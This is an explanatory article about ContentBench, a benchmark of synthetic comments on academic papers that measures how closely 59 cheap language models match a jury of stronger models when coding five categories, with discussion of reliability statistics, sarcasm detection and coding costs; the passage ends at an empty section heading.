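# ContentBench: how far low-cost language models can replace human coders in content analysis

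## Content analysis and the work of human coders

ContentBench is a public benchmark that tests whether cheap language models can sort social-science texts into categories as people do. It consists of a fixed set of test items, each with an answer attached. Michael Haman of the Czech University of Life Sciences Prague ran 59 models on it in September 2025 and presented it in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, a paper dated 23 February 2026. The best model matched the benchmark's answers on 99.8% of 1,000 short posts. Three stronger AI models had set those answers, so the figure measures agreement with AI labels rather than with those of trained people.

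Content analysis is the research method of sorting texts, such as newspaper editorials, speeches, advertisements or social media posts, into defined categories so that researchers can count and compare them. Researchers call assigning a category "coding" and the people who do it "coders". In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) describe the method's aim as "replicable and valid inferences from texts", following a textbook by the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff. An inference is replicable if a second team following the same rules would reach it, and valid if the categories capture the concept the researcher had in mind.

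### A study coded by hand

Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, publishes a yearly measure of how far governments and societies restrict religion in 198 countries and territories. Majumdar and Bestvater (2026) report in *Can AI Research Tools Help Code Data About Restrictions on Religion?* that five trained coders typically spend about four months going through national constitutions and reports from the US government, the United Nations and human rights groups. The coders answer more than 30 questions about each country, such as whether the constitution provides for religious freedom and whether mobs, organisations or individuals harassed religious groups that year. The questions, with the definitions and rules for answering them, form the codebook.

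Under the methodology of Pew Research Center's *More Countries Had Elevated Levels of Social Hostilities Involving Religion in 2023*, two coders rate each case separately, without seeing each other's ratings. A research analyst then compares the two sets of answers and discusses the differences with the coders until they agree on a single score for each question. Pew combines the scores into two ten-point indexes, one for government restrictions and one for social hostilities.

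Researchers pay two people to code the same texts because one person's reading may be idiosyncratic. Intercoder reliability is the degree to which coders working separately from the same codebook choose the same categories. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, set conditions for measuring it. The coders must not consult each other and should be ordinary enough that another team could find people like them, and the texts should be a random sample of the collection.

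For every question, Pew's coders search the documents for relevant facts and then decide which category those facts fall under. Majumdar and Bestvater note that the search takes most of the time. ContentBench tests only the categorizing, since each post is supplied ready to code. A model that categorizes well would therefore save Pew a modest part of its four months, but it could save nearly all of the coding time in a study of 50,000 short posts.

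Careful coders can disagree about a passage and both have good reasons, because, as Nakamura and colleagues stress, readers bring meaning to a text. A stricter codebook reduces this disagreement but can miss differences in meaning, so a codebook that is useful for interpretive work leaves some texts open to argument. For example, a rule such as "count every post containing the word *impressive*" would give identical results whoever applied it, but it would count sincere praise and mockery together.

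To score a coder or a model, a researcher needs a category to treat as correct for each text, called the reference label. It usually comes from trained coders, often from the cases where they agree. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, note that agreement is called "reliability" when it is between two raters and "validity" when it is between a rater and a gold standard. How well the second kind of agreement shows validity depends on the quality of the standard. The ContentBench website reports its results as "accuracy", while the paper mostly uses "agreement with jury labels", which is safer because it doesn't assume the labels are correct.

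### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of texts to which two coders give the same category, but it does not account for matches that happen by chance. Two coders choosing at random between two equally likely categories will agree on about half the texts, and with five such categories they will still agree on about a fifth. Seventy per cent agreement is therefore a much better result with five categories than with two.

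Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck. If P<sub>o</sub> is the agreement observed and P<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>).

The chance term in kappa depends on how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

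α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>,

where D<sub>o</sub> is the disagreement observed and D<sub>e</sub> the disagreement to expect if the categories had no relation to the texts. It also runs from 1 for perfect reliability to 0 for none, and it can fall below 0 when coders disagree more than chance would have them do. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend alpha as the standard because it handles any number of coders, gaps in the data and ranked as well as unranked categories. They also object that kappa takes each coder's habits as its baseline, so that two coders who use the categories with different frequencies can score higher for it.

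Both corrections can turn a high percentage into a low score. Suppose two coders read 100 posts and mark each as sarcastic or not. The counts below come from one of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, with sarcasm in place of their unnamed category.

| | Coder B: not sarcastic | Coder B: sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: not sarcastic** | 85 | 5 |
| **Coder A: sarcastic** | 5 | 5 |

The coders agree on 85 + 5 = 90 posts, or 90%. But each coder says "not sarcastic" 90 times out of 100, so they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the posts. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Alpha is almost the same, at 0.45.

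Moving the five posts that both coders called sarcastic into the top left cell leaves agreement at 90% but lowers kappa to −0.05, because the coders no longer agree that any post is sarcastic.

This also happens with real data. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators recorded whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly all had randomised individuals. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was 0.04.

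Statisticians disagree about what to do here. Zec and colleagues regard the low kappa as misleading and prefer Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that stays close to percent agreement. Shankar and Bangdiwala favour a different coefficient for similar reasons. Some researchers go back to percent agreement itself. *A content analysis of the characteristics of the popular mental health podcasts* uses it because many of the study's categories were rare or nearly universal. This is defensible for describing a collection as a whole, but it is a poor choice when the rare category is the subject of the study. In the example where the coders never agree on a sarcastic post, AC1 is 0.89, and a researcher relying on it would wrongly conclude that the data on sarcasm were reliable.

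Convention partly determines what counts as a good reliability score. Pew reports an interrater reliability of 0.72 for its religion data and notes that researchers generally consider scores near or above 0.7 good. Hayes and Krippendorff call an alpha of 0.76 "a modest degree of reliability". ContentBench's 99.8% is plain percent agreement, but correcting for chance would hardly change it. Sarcastic posts make up 600 of the 1,000, and the other four categories have 100 each, which puts chance agreement near 40% and kappa at about 0.997.

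A single agreement figure also doesn't show which categories a coder gets wrong, but recall and precision do. Suppose the reference labels classify 10 of 100 posts as sarcastic, and a model labels 20 as sarcastic, including 8 of those 10. Percent agreement is 86%, but the model's recall, the share of sarcastic posts it found, is 8/10 or 80%, and its precision, the share of its "sarcastic" labels that were right, is only 8/20 or 40%.

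F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.53 here. The ordinary average would be 0.60. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure, so a model cannot get a high F1 by labelling everything sarcastic. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all categories, weighted equally however rare each category is. Haman reports it for the half of ContentBench in which the five categories are equally common. The other half consists entirely of sarcastic posts, so no model can wrongly label a post sarcastic. Precision is therefore meaningless for that half, and Haman uses only recall.

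### A language model as a coder

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues or answers the text a user gives it. To use one as a coder, a researcher writes a prompt that contains the codebook and one text to classify, and the model returns a label. A short script repeats this for every text in the collection, using a separate request each time so that earlier texts do not affect later ones.

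Haman's prompt is very short. It casts the model as an expert research assistant, defines each of the five categories in one sentence, and then gives the post with an instruction to return only the label. The definition of sarcastic critique is: "The post uses positive language with an ironic tone to express criticism." Codebooks for human coders usually contain pages of examples and decision rules, which Haman left out to save money because providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word).

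The prompt and post together average about 295 tokens, and the label about 5. Coding 50,000 posts therefore takes roughly 15 million input tokens. At $0.10 per million, the input costs about $1.50, and the output adds a little more.

A language model's temperature setting affects its reliability as a coder. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the temperature controls how random the choice among them is. At a temperature of 0, the model always or almost always picks the most likely token. At 1, it sometimes picks a less likely one, so the same post may get a different label on a second run. Haman set the temperature to 0 for all 59 models. Haman defines this kind of coder as a specific model version together with its prompt and settings. Changing any of these is more like hiring a new coder than reminding the old one.

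### Crowd workers and the first ChatGPT comparison

Before language models could do this work, researchers who could not afford trained coders for a whole collection often hired crowd workers, who do small online tasks for a few cents each. The best-known marketplace for this work was Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Commonly, research assistants carefully coded a small sample and crowd workers supplied most of the labels. The crowd workers' labels were noisier, which Nakamura and colleagues attribute to less training, less expertise and less reason to pay attention.

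Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, compared that labour with ChatGPT a few months after its release. They used 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation, the screening of users' posts by online platforms. The tasks included judging whether a text was relevant and identifying its topic and its stance on a US law. Political science students trained by the team supplied the reference labels. Crowd workers and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, then got the same written instructions.

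ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on Mechanical Turk. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about one-thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's label. At those rates, 50,000 labels would have cost around $150 from ChatGPT and $4,500 from Mechanical Turk.

Gilardi and colleagues measured ChatGPT's accuracy only on texts where two trained coders had agreed, and they treated those coders' label as correct, so the study could not show that ChatGPT was more accurate than trained coders. Its accuracy at classifying texts as relevant or irrelevant was also not high, ranging from 59% to 83% across the four sets of texts.

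They also found that two runs of ChatGPT agreed more often than two people did. The runs gave the same label 91% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97% at 0.2, compared with 79% for pairs of trained coders and 56% for pairs of crowd workers. But two runs of one model are hardly independent, since a model that misreads sarcasm in one run will tend to misread it in the next. Their agreement is closer to that of one person coding the same texts twice than to agreement between two people.

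Both sides of the comparison are now out of date. Many cheap models score far above GPT-3.5 Turbo on ContentBench. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were already using AI to do their tasks. The marketplace closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Crowd coding continues elsewhere, and Nakamura and colleagues used 165 crowd coders in their study, though their main comparison was between language models and three doctoral students.

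## How ContentBench was built

ResearchTalk v1.0, the set of posts used in ContentBench, contains 1,000 comments in English by fictional people about fictional academic papers. Two AI models wrote the posts, three models labelled them, and Haman checked the result. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, by contrast, had students label real texts.

### Why the posts are synthetic

Haman avoided real posts mainly for legal and ethical reasons. People who comment online have not consented to being test material, platforms' terms of service may forbid reuse, and the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR) restricts how researchers use personal data. A public benchmark makes these problems worse because its maker has to republish every post, and readers may be able to identify the writers.

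Synthetic posts also let Haman control how many posts were in each category. Sarcastic critiques may be rare in a random sample of real comments on research, so a researcher who wanted 100 of them might have to read thousands of comments, whereas a language model can write 100 on request.

In many studies, several coders label a subset of the texts to establish reliability, and a single coder then labels each remaining text, usually without recording reasons. When a model disagrees with one of those single-coder labels, it is hard to tell which is wrong. Haman argues that a mismatch is more likely to be the tested model's mistake when three strong models have agreed on the label. That holds only if the three models do not share mistakes.

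Another advantage of new posts over existing collections is that the models tested in September 2025 had almost certainly not been trained on them. This advantage fades with time, since the posts and labels are now public and developers may include them in the training data of later models.

Haman concedes that synthetic posts may not capture the range of language and context on real platforms. For example, a real reply often makes sense only when read with the post it answers, whereas each ContentBench post can be understood on its own.

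### The five categories

Haman wrote two versions of the codebook. The labelling models and the 59 tested models received the short definitions in the middle column below. The two models that wrote the posts received slightly different definitions, with the main additions shown in the right-hand column.

| Category | Definition for the coding models | Added for the writing models |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine praise | "expresses straightforward and sincere praise for the paper" | The praise must be plausible in context |
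| Genuine critique | "presents a direct and non-ironic criticism of the paper" | The criticism must be "non-adversarial" |
| Sarcastic critique | "uses positive language with an ironic tone to express criticism" | Exaggerated praise must clash with weak data |
| Neutral query | "asks a straightforward question for the purpose of clarification" | The question must not be rhetorical |
| Procedural statement | "accurately describes a standard and valid scientific procedure" | The tone must be neutral |

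The procedural category, the least obvious one, covers posts that report a normal step in research, such as preregistration (publishing a study's plan before starting it) or a power analysis (working out how large a sample the study needs). A coder has to know something about research to apply it, because the definition requires the procedure to be valid. A post that calmly described an invalid procedure would not clearly fit any category.

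ContentBench also has no "other" category. A researcher coding real comments on papers would need one for bare links, off-topic jokes and posts that mix praise with a question. ContentBench does not need one because a model wrote each post to fit one of the five categories.

The two versions differ most on sarcasm. The coding models received a definition that covers irony in general, but the writing models received instructions for only one kind, in which someone praises a weak result too enthusiastically. ContentBench therefore mostly tests that kind. A model could do well on it and still miss sarcasm that depends on a shared joke or on knowing who is speaking.

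### Writing the posts

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models available in September 2025, each wrote half of the posts. Haman chose an even split so that the posts would not all share one model's style. Each request used the same long prompt, with a single target category at the end.

The prompt gives the model the role of a specialist in adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make another model fail. Haman asked for posts that would be very difficult for a standard language model to classify but easy for a human expert. The prompt also lists weaknesses to exploit, including reliance on keywords, literal reading and a lack of common sense.

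To keep the posts realistic, Haman required each one to make a single point, sound like a real academic and describe something that could plausibly appear in a paper. Haman ruled out parody and suggested subtler flaws: a low correlation, a borderline p-value or a slightly small sample for a quantitative study, a rather narrow pool of participants for a qualitative study, and a small logical inconsistency for a theoretical paper. The target length was about 80 words, without hashtags, emojis, quotation marks or line breaks.

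The bans on emojis, hashtags and parody make the task harder. People often use emojis and hashtags online to signal that they are joking, and an absurd claim would reveal the sarcasm.

Haman did not check whether the first 500 posts were difficult before accepting them. Their difficulty depended on how well GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the instructions. The results suggest that these two models wrote difficult posts mainly in the sarcasm category, since the 59 models tested averaged above 93% recall in each of the other four. Haman also does not report a test with human coders, so the claim that experts find the posts easy rests on the prompt's design and Haman's own reading.

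Generating many posts from one prompt can also make them formulaic. Haman shows three sarcastic examples in the paper and on ContentBench's website, *Testing LLMs for Content Analysis*. All three open with delight at a named paper and report a p-value between 0.047 and 0.049, and two end with a sentence beginning "A model of how". Three posts are too few to show what the other 597 sarcastic posts are like. But if the pattern is common, the 600 posts amount to fewer than 600 independent tests, because a model that detects the sarcasm in one will probably detect it in many.

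### A sarcastic post in detail

One of the three examples is about an invented paper called *Micro-gestural Synchrony Predicts Team Performance in Hybrid Meetings*. The commenter is "thrilled" by it, describes its robustness as "exceptional" and calls it a "masterclass". The commenter ends by saying this sort of precision is "exactly what the field needs". A coder who relied only on these words would label the post as genuine praise.

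The numbers are much less impressive. The correlation between synchrony and performance is 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.036, so synchrony accounts for less than 4% of the variation in performance. The invented study's p-value is 0.048, just below the 0.05 threshold that researchers conventionally use for statistical significance. The p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong if synchrony and performance were unrelated.

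The commenter then says the association holds in every version of the analysis, "provided participant 12 remains in the sample". By the standard test, a correlation of 0.19 gives a p-value of 0.048 in a sample of about 110 people, so the whole finding would depend on one of them. A robust finding survives reasonable changes to the analysis, and leaving out a single participant is a very mild change. Participant 12 also had the highest synchrony in the study, and an extreme case like that can produce a correlation almost by itself.

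The commenter uses technical terms to make the flaw sound like a virtue. A "boundary condition" is normally a limit on where a theory applies, for example only in small teams, but here it means the presence of participant 12. The commenter also claims to be confident in the result's "generalizability", the extent to which a finding holds beyond the people studied, although the result does not even hold for the rest of the sample.

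Of the 59 models, 12 labelled the post as sarcastic critique and 47 labelled it as genuine praise. Eleven correctly labelled another sarcastic post, which admired a two-minute mindfulness exercise that raised students' scores by 0.8 points on a 100-point test. Both posts are harder than usual, since the models correctly labelled an average of 52% of the sarcastic posts in the same half of the benchmark.

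A human coder would need to know some statistics to get the full joke, though the admission that the effect "disappears" without one participant might be enough of a clue. The post therefore tests knowledge of research as well as the ability to recognize tone. A political science student would probably understand it, but many crowd workers might not.

### Labelling by a jury of models

The jury consisted of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Each model received the post with the short classification prompt and returned one label, without access to the others' labels. Haman kept a post only if all three labels matched.

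For the 500 posts in the core split, 100 in each category, the unanimous label also had to match the category the post was written to fit. If GPT-5 had written a post as a sarcastic critique and all three jurors had labeled it genuine praise, Haman would have discarded it.

The jury agreed unanimously on 500 of 518 candidates (96.5%), so it rejected very few. Those 500 seem to make up the split. If so, the jurors never all agreed on a category other than the intended one. Haman takes the high rate as a sign that the definitions are clear enough for these models. A high rate is also to be expected because the writing model was told to produce a perfect example of a category. The rate doesn't show how many real comments are ambiguous. In Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli's study, which used real texts, pairs of trained coders agreed 79% of the time.

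GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro served as both writers and jurors, so one of the jurors for each post had also written it. Haman argues that the unanimity rule stops any single model from deciding a label. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote none of the posts and could veto any of them. The rule offers less protection against a misreading that all three models share.

After the jury had finished, Haman read all 1,000 posts with their labels and looked for obvious mismatches. Only one person did this check, and it is easier to accept a label you can already see than to come up with it independently. Haman therefore describes the check as quality control and says it does not replace intercoder reliability. The paper does not report how many labels looked doubtful.

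### The hard-sarcasm split

The other 500 posts are all sarcastic critiques that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, misclassified. Haman first ran the model on each candidate with the same short prompt and discarded the posts it correctly labeled "sarcastic critique". The remaining candidates went to the jury, and a post entered the split only if all three jurors labeled it sarcastic.

GPT-3.5 Turbo failed every one of these posts by design, so it is not a useful comparison on them. Haman therefore reports its score only for the core split, where it matched 79.6% of the labels.

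Despite its name, the hard-sarcasm split was barely harder for the tested models than the sarcastic posts in the core split. Average recall across Haman's full leaderboard was 51% on the hard-sarcasm split and 52% on the core split's sarcastic posts. This is probably because GPT-3.5 Turbo missed most sarcasm anyway, so the filter removed few candidates. Its core score is consistent with this, since a model that coded the other four categories perfectly and missed every sarcastic post would get 80%. Haman does not report how many candidates the filter removed, which would show whether this explanation is right.

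The split has a larger effect on the combined score. With 600 sarcastic posts out of 1,000, a model that always answered "sarcastic critique" would score 60%, while one that classified everything else perfectly but never detected sarcasm would score 40%. The overall ranking therefore mainly reflects how well models detect this kind of sarcasm, and Haman advises reading it together with the separate results for each split.

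### Testing the 59 models

Haman accessed Google's and OpenAI's models through those companies' own APIs, which let a program send text to a model and receive an answer. For most of the others, Haman used OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. The models included commercial ones and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download.

Haman gave every model the same prompt and did not adjust it to suit any of them. A fixed prompt prevents a researcher from trying different wordings until a favoured model wins. However, a low score may partly reflect a poor fit between the model and the prompt. In a real study, a researcher could add examples and decision rules, and might get better results from the same model.

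Haman mostly left out reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Providers charge for that text, and its length varies from post to post, so the cost of a large project is hard to predict. Haman did include the smaller GPT-5 models, but set them to minimal reasoning. The jurors, by contrast, were all reasoning models, so the benchmark measures how closely a cheap model's quick answers can match those of expensive models that reason through each post first.

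A model counted as low-cost if its input price was at most $0.15 per million tokens. Haman focused on low-cost models because a study may involve tens of thousands of texts, and most researchers will not pay for the strongest models at that scale. The definition leaves out the output price, which makes little difference because the labels are so short.

The rule uses the lowest price a provider publishes, including discounts for batch processing, where the customer submits many requests together and waits for the results. Google halves its prices for batches, and Gemini 2.5 Flash qualified only because this discount brought its input price down to exactly $0.15. But Haman calculated the reported costs mostly from the ordinary prices, so a researcher who can wait may pay about half as much for some models.

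A fixed limit in dollars will exclude different models as prices change. On Google's autumn 2026 price list, the current Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.375 per million input tokens even at the batch rate, so it would not qualify. The smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would qualify, again at exactly $0.15. If Haman keeps the limit, an updated leaderboard would have to compare the 2025 Flash models with the cheaper 2026 Flash-Lite models.

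### The wider suite and its website

ResearchTalk is meant to be the first of several tracks, each covering one kind of text. Haman plans others on political discourse, media coverage and education, and invites other researchers to contribute more. Each track has numbered versions. If someone corrects or adds posts, the old version remains available, so earlier scores can still be interpreted.

A new track can take its reference labels from experts, several trained coders or crowd workers instead of a jury of models, provided its makers document the procedure. Haman names human reference labels as a goal for future tracks. These would help more than another batch of synthetic posts in judging whether models can replace human coders.

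In *BenCSSmark*, Chatelain, Ollion and colleagues argue for such projects because benchmarks shape research agendas and commercial decisions as well as measuring progress, and the prominent ones largely omit social-science tasks. A suite with many tracks could help fill that gap, but one track about comments on academic papers covers very little of it.

The website offers a quiz for people who want to compare themselves with the models. It contains 100 posts, 20 from each category, in ten sets of ten. Because of this mix, someone who recognised no sarcasm could score 80% on the quiz but only 40% on all 1,000 posts, so quiz scores should not be compared with the overall leaderboard.

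The website and the paper also describe the labelling differently. According to the website, the jury agreed on each post twice, in independent runs. The paper describes a single round of jury labelling, followed by a review by Haman that the website does not mention. A second run could have removed posts on which a juror's answer changed between runs. The paper is more detailed, so without further documentation it is safer to assume one round.

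Visitors to the website could also easily misunderstand the mix of posts, because ContentBench presents them as 1,000 posts covering five categories without explaining that 60% are sarcastic or that GPT-3.5 Turbo helped select half of them. The site does explain why the jurors are not in the ranking. They would automatically score 100%, because every post on which one of them disagreed has been removed.

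The project has changed little since the paper came out. As of early December 2026, ResearchTalk v1.0 appears to be the only track, and there is no sign of a newer version or a leaderboard with later models. In May 2026 the website still had a notice that more information was coming soon, and its suggested citation listed the place of publication as "Journal Name".

Several of the tested models are no longer available. Google withdrew the top-scoring model, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 17 February 2026, according to *Model Deprecations & Discontinuations & Redirections*, a list kept by the software project Nekro Agent. Haman submitted the paper six days later. The same list gives 31 March as the closing date for the third-placed model, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

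One of the jurors, GPT-5, is also due to be withdrawn. Private DevOps, a technology company, reports that OpenAI will remove the August 2025 version from its API on 11 December 2026, along with GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano. Microsoft's Azure cloud service has a separate timetable. Researchers will still be able to score new models against the existing labels, but once GPT-5 is no longer available anywhere, nobody will be able to repeat the original labelling or extend the track with the same jury. Haman expected this sort of problem and wants the suite to help researchers find open-weight models that run on an ordinary computer, where no provider can withdraw them.

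## What the 59 models scored and what the coding costs

Agreement with the jury labels ranged from 99.8% for the best of the 59 models to 32.3% for the worst. The table lists eleven of the models, with their ranks on Haman's full leaderboard. The last column shows costs scaled up from what Haman paid to code the 1,000 benchmark posts.

| Rank | Model | Agreement (%) | Core macro-F1 | Hard-sarcasm recall (%) | Cost of 50,000 posts |
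|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 99.8 | 0.996 | 100.0 | $5.10 |
| 3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Preview | 99.4 | 0.992 | 99.6 | $1.59 |
| 5 | GPT-5 Mini | 99.0 | 0.990 | 99.0 | $5.03 |
| 6 | GLM 4 32B | 98.7 | 0.986 | 98.8 | $1.47 |
| 18 | Llama 3.3 70B | 94.7 | 0.978 | 91.6 | $0.19 |
| 22 | Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 84.1 | 0.935 | 74.6 | $1.56 |
| 30 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 66.5 | 0.867 | 46.4 | $0.46 |
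| 38 | GPT-4o-mini | 54.5 | 0.808 | 25.8 | $2.31 |
| 45 | GPT-5 Nano | 40.5 | 0.717 | 4.6 | $0.98 |
| 46 | Llama 3.2 3B | 40.3 | 0.742 | 4.2 | $0.30 |
| 59 | LFM 3B | 32.3 | 0.553 | 2.8 | $0.33 |

### How precise the top score is

The winner, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched 998 of the 1,000 labels. It matched all 500 in the hard-sarcasm split, so both misses were among the 500 core posts, where its agreement was 99.6%. Because the two splits are the same size, any model's core agreement is twice its overall agreement minus its hard-sarcasm recall.

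Two misses give only a rough estimate of the error rate. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well for proportions close to 100%, gives a 95% range of about 99.3% to 99.9%. That would mean about 30 to 360 mismatches in 50,000 similar posts. The range accounts only for chance in which posts the benchmark contains. It also treats the posts as independent, so it is too narrow if many of the sarcastic posts follow one pattern.

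The order of the top three models could easily be chance. The winner missed two posts, and the third-placed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Preview, missed six. Even if those six included both of the winner's misses, which would be the strongest evidence for a real difference, a standard test for paired results (McNemar's) would give a p-value of 0.125. At Haman's prices, the winner costs $3.51 more per 50,000 posts and might produce 200 more matches or none.

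Repeated runs also add some noise. GPT-4o-mini appears on the leaderboard twice, under its general name and under the name of its July 2024 version. OpenAI's retirement list includes only that version, so the two entries are probably the same model. They scored 54.5% and 55.0%, and at least seven posts must have received different labels in the two runs, although Haman set the temperature to 0. A strong model probably varies less, since fewer posts are borderline for it, but a gap of four posts is still too small a basis for choosing a model.

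### Sarcasm and the overall score

A program that always answered "sarcastic critique" would score 60%, higher than 25 of the 59 models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 Nano. On the core split, the same program would score 20%, while GPT-4o-mini scored 83%.

The models averaged 52% recall on sarcastic critiques in the core split. They did much better on the other four categories, averaging 96% on genuine critiques and neutral queries, 94% on genuine praise and 93% on procedural statements.

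Few models were close to that average. On the hard-sarcasm split, 19 models found at least 90% of the sarcasm and 14 found less than 10%, including three that found none. A researcher who picked one of the 59 models at random would have had about a one in three chance of getting a good one for this task and a one in four chance of getting a nearly useless one.

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each category, so failing at a single category lowers the whole score. A model that coded four categories perfectly but labeled every sarcastic post as genuine praise would match 80% of the core split. Its F1 would be 0 for sarcasm and only 0.67 for praise, because half the posts it labeled as praise would be sarcastic. With perfect scores in the other three categories, its macro-F1 would be 0.73. GPT-5 Nano scored 0.72 and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.74, so both behaved much like this hypothetical model.

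The median model, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, scored 66.5% overall. It is also the median on each split, with 86.6% on the core split and 46.4% on the hard-sarcasm split. It gets about an eighth of its labels wrong on the core split, where the categories appear in equal numbers, so the overall error rate of a third could mislead readers about how a typical cheap model performs.

Average scores would be higher still on a collection with less sarcasm. If 2% of the posts were sarcastic and the other four categories shared the rest equally, the recall figures above imply that the average model would match about 94% of the labels, compared with 86% on the core split and 68.5% on all 1,000 posts. It would still miss about half of the sarcasm, which would be hard to tell from the overall score.

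The mix of posts also affects the ranking. LongCat Flash Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, matched 99% of the core split, as many posts as GPT-5 Mini. It ranks thirteenth instead of fifth because it missed 29 of the hard-sarcasm posts, while GPT-5 Mini missed 5. For someone coding mainly questions and plain criticism, the two models are equally good, and LongCat costs half as much.

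Within a family of models, larger ones generally scored higher. Gemma 3, Google's open-weight family, scored 97.1% with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), 70.6% with 12 billion and 36.3% with 4 billion. But models of the same size could score very differently. Three entries for Mistral 7B Instruct, each with about 7 billion parameters, scored 37.3%, 66.5% and 80.5%.

Higher-priced models did not reliably score higher. GPT-4o-mini cost twelve times as much as Llama 3.3 70B and scored 40 points lower. The price of Llama 3.3 70B does look unusually low, at little more than one cent per million tokens. According to ContentBench's website, companies selling through OpenRouter may offer temporary discounts, and this may have been one. The older Llama 3.1 70B scored about the same as Llama 3.3 70B and cost $1.54, which is probably closer to the normal cost for a model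 of that size.

### The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo

GPT-3.5 Turbo is Haman's baseline. The comparison with it is fair on the core split because it wasn't used to select those 500 posts and it received the same prompt as the other models. It matched 398 of the labels, or 79.6%. Forty of the 59 low-cost models did better and 19 did worse.

The best of them misclassified 2 posts, while GPT-3.5 Turbo misclassified 102. Only 100 posts in the core split are sarcastic, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have misclassified at least two posts that aren't. Nearly all its other mistakes could have been on sarcastic posts, but Haman does not break its score down by category.

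The hard-sarcasm split can't be used to compare GPT-3.5 Turbo fairly with other models, because Haman built it from posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread. If he had used GPT-4o-mini as the filter instead, that model would have scored zero and GPT-3.5 Turbo would probably have scored above zero. In the paper's abstract, Haman describes the top models' 97–99% agreement on all 1,000 posts as far above GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the core split, which allows a fair comparison, the improvement is still large: the ten top-ranked models scored 96.0% to 99.6%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 79.6%.

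Haman suggests that when studies using GPT-3.5 Turbo found language models bad at interpretive coding, their conclusions may no longer hold. This is plausible if the models failed on the kind of sarcasm found in ContentBench. But newer models are not always better coders. GPT-4o-mini matched only 18 more core posts than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-5 Nano matched 16 fewer. The minimal reasoning setting may partly explain GPT-5 Nano's score, although GPT-5 Mini did very well with the same setting.

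### Where the $5.10 comes from

The cost of coding N posts is

cost = N × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000,

where the token counts are per post and the prices are per million tokens. With 295 input tokens and 5 output tokens, 50,000 posts use 14.75 million input tokens and 0.25 million output tokens.

In September 2025, according to VentureBeat, Google's on-demand prices for Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, the top-scoring model, were $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the input costs $4.43 and the output $0.63, for a total of $5.05. Haman's figure, based on the tokens Google billed, is $5.10. For the Flash Lite preview, at $0.10 and $0.40, the same calculation gives $1.58, one cent below Haman's figure.

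Haman also offers a shortcut for estimating the cost: multiply the input price by 15. This works well for most of the models, but its estimate of $4.50 for the top-scoring model is too low because Google charges more than eight times as much for that model's output as for its input.

Google's half-price batch processing would have cut the winner's cost from $5.10 to about $2.55. ContentBench's website advertises "tens of thousands of posts per dollar" at up to 99% accuracy in its headline. That is true of the Flash Lite preview, which coded about 31,000 posts per dollar, but the winner coded only about 9,800.

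The Gemma models cost Haman nothing because Google offered free access to them through its API. Google uses content from its free tier to improve its products, which it does not do with content from paying customers. This is not a problem for synthetic posts, but a team with interview transcripts or private messages would need to pay or run the model on its own computers.

Human labels cost far more. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, online workers labelled 5,000 items for $416, or about 8 cents each. In the same study, GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than most on Haman's leaderboard, labelled 25,974 comments for $28. At those rates, 50,000 labels would cost about $4,160 from people and $54 from GPT-5.2.

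For a study of 50,000 short posts, choosing the ContentBench winner over GPT-5.2 saves around $50. Most funded projects could afford the $54 that GPT-5.2 would cost, which weakens Haman's reason for testing only low-cost models. The saving matters more at larger scales, since coding five million posts would cost $510 with the winner and about $5,400 with GPT-5.2.

These figures exclude the cost of writing the codebook and checking the labels. At the TikTok study's rate, having online workers label 500 posts as a check would cost about $42, eight times as much as the winning model's labels for all 50,000. Trained coders would cost even more. When a cheap model does the coding, most of the budget therefore goes to paying people.

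### Putting many texts in one prompt

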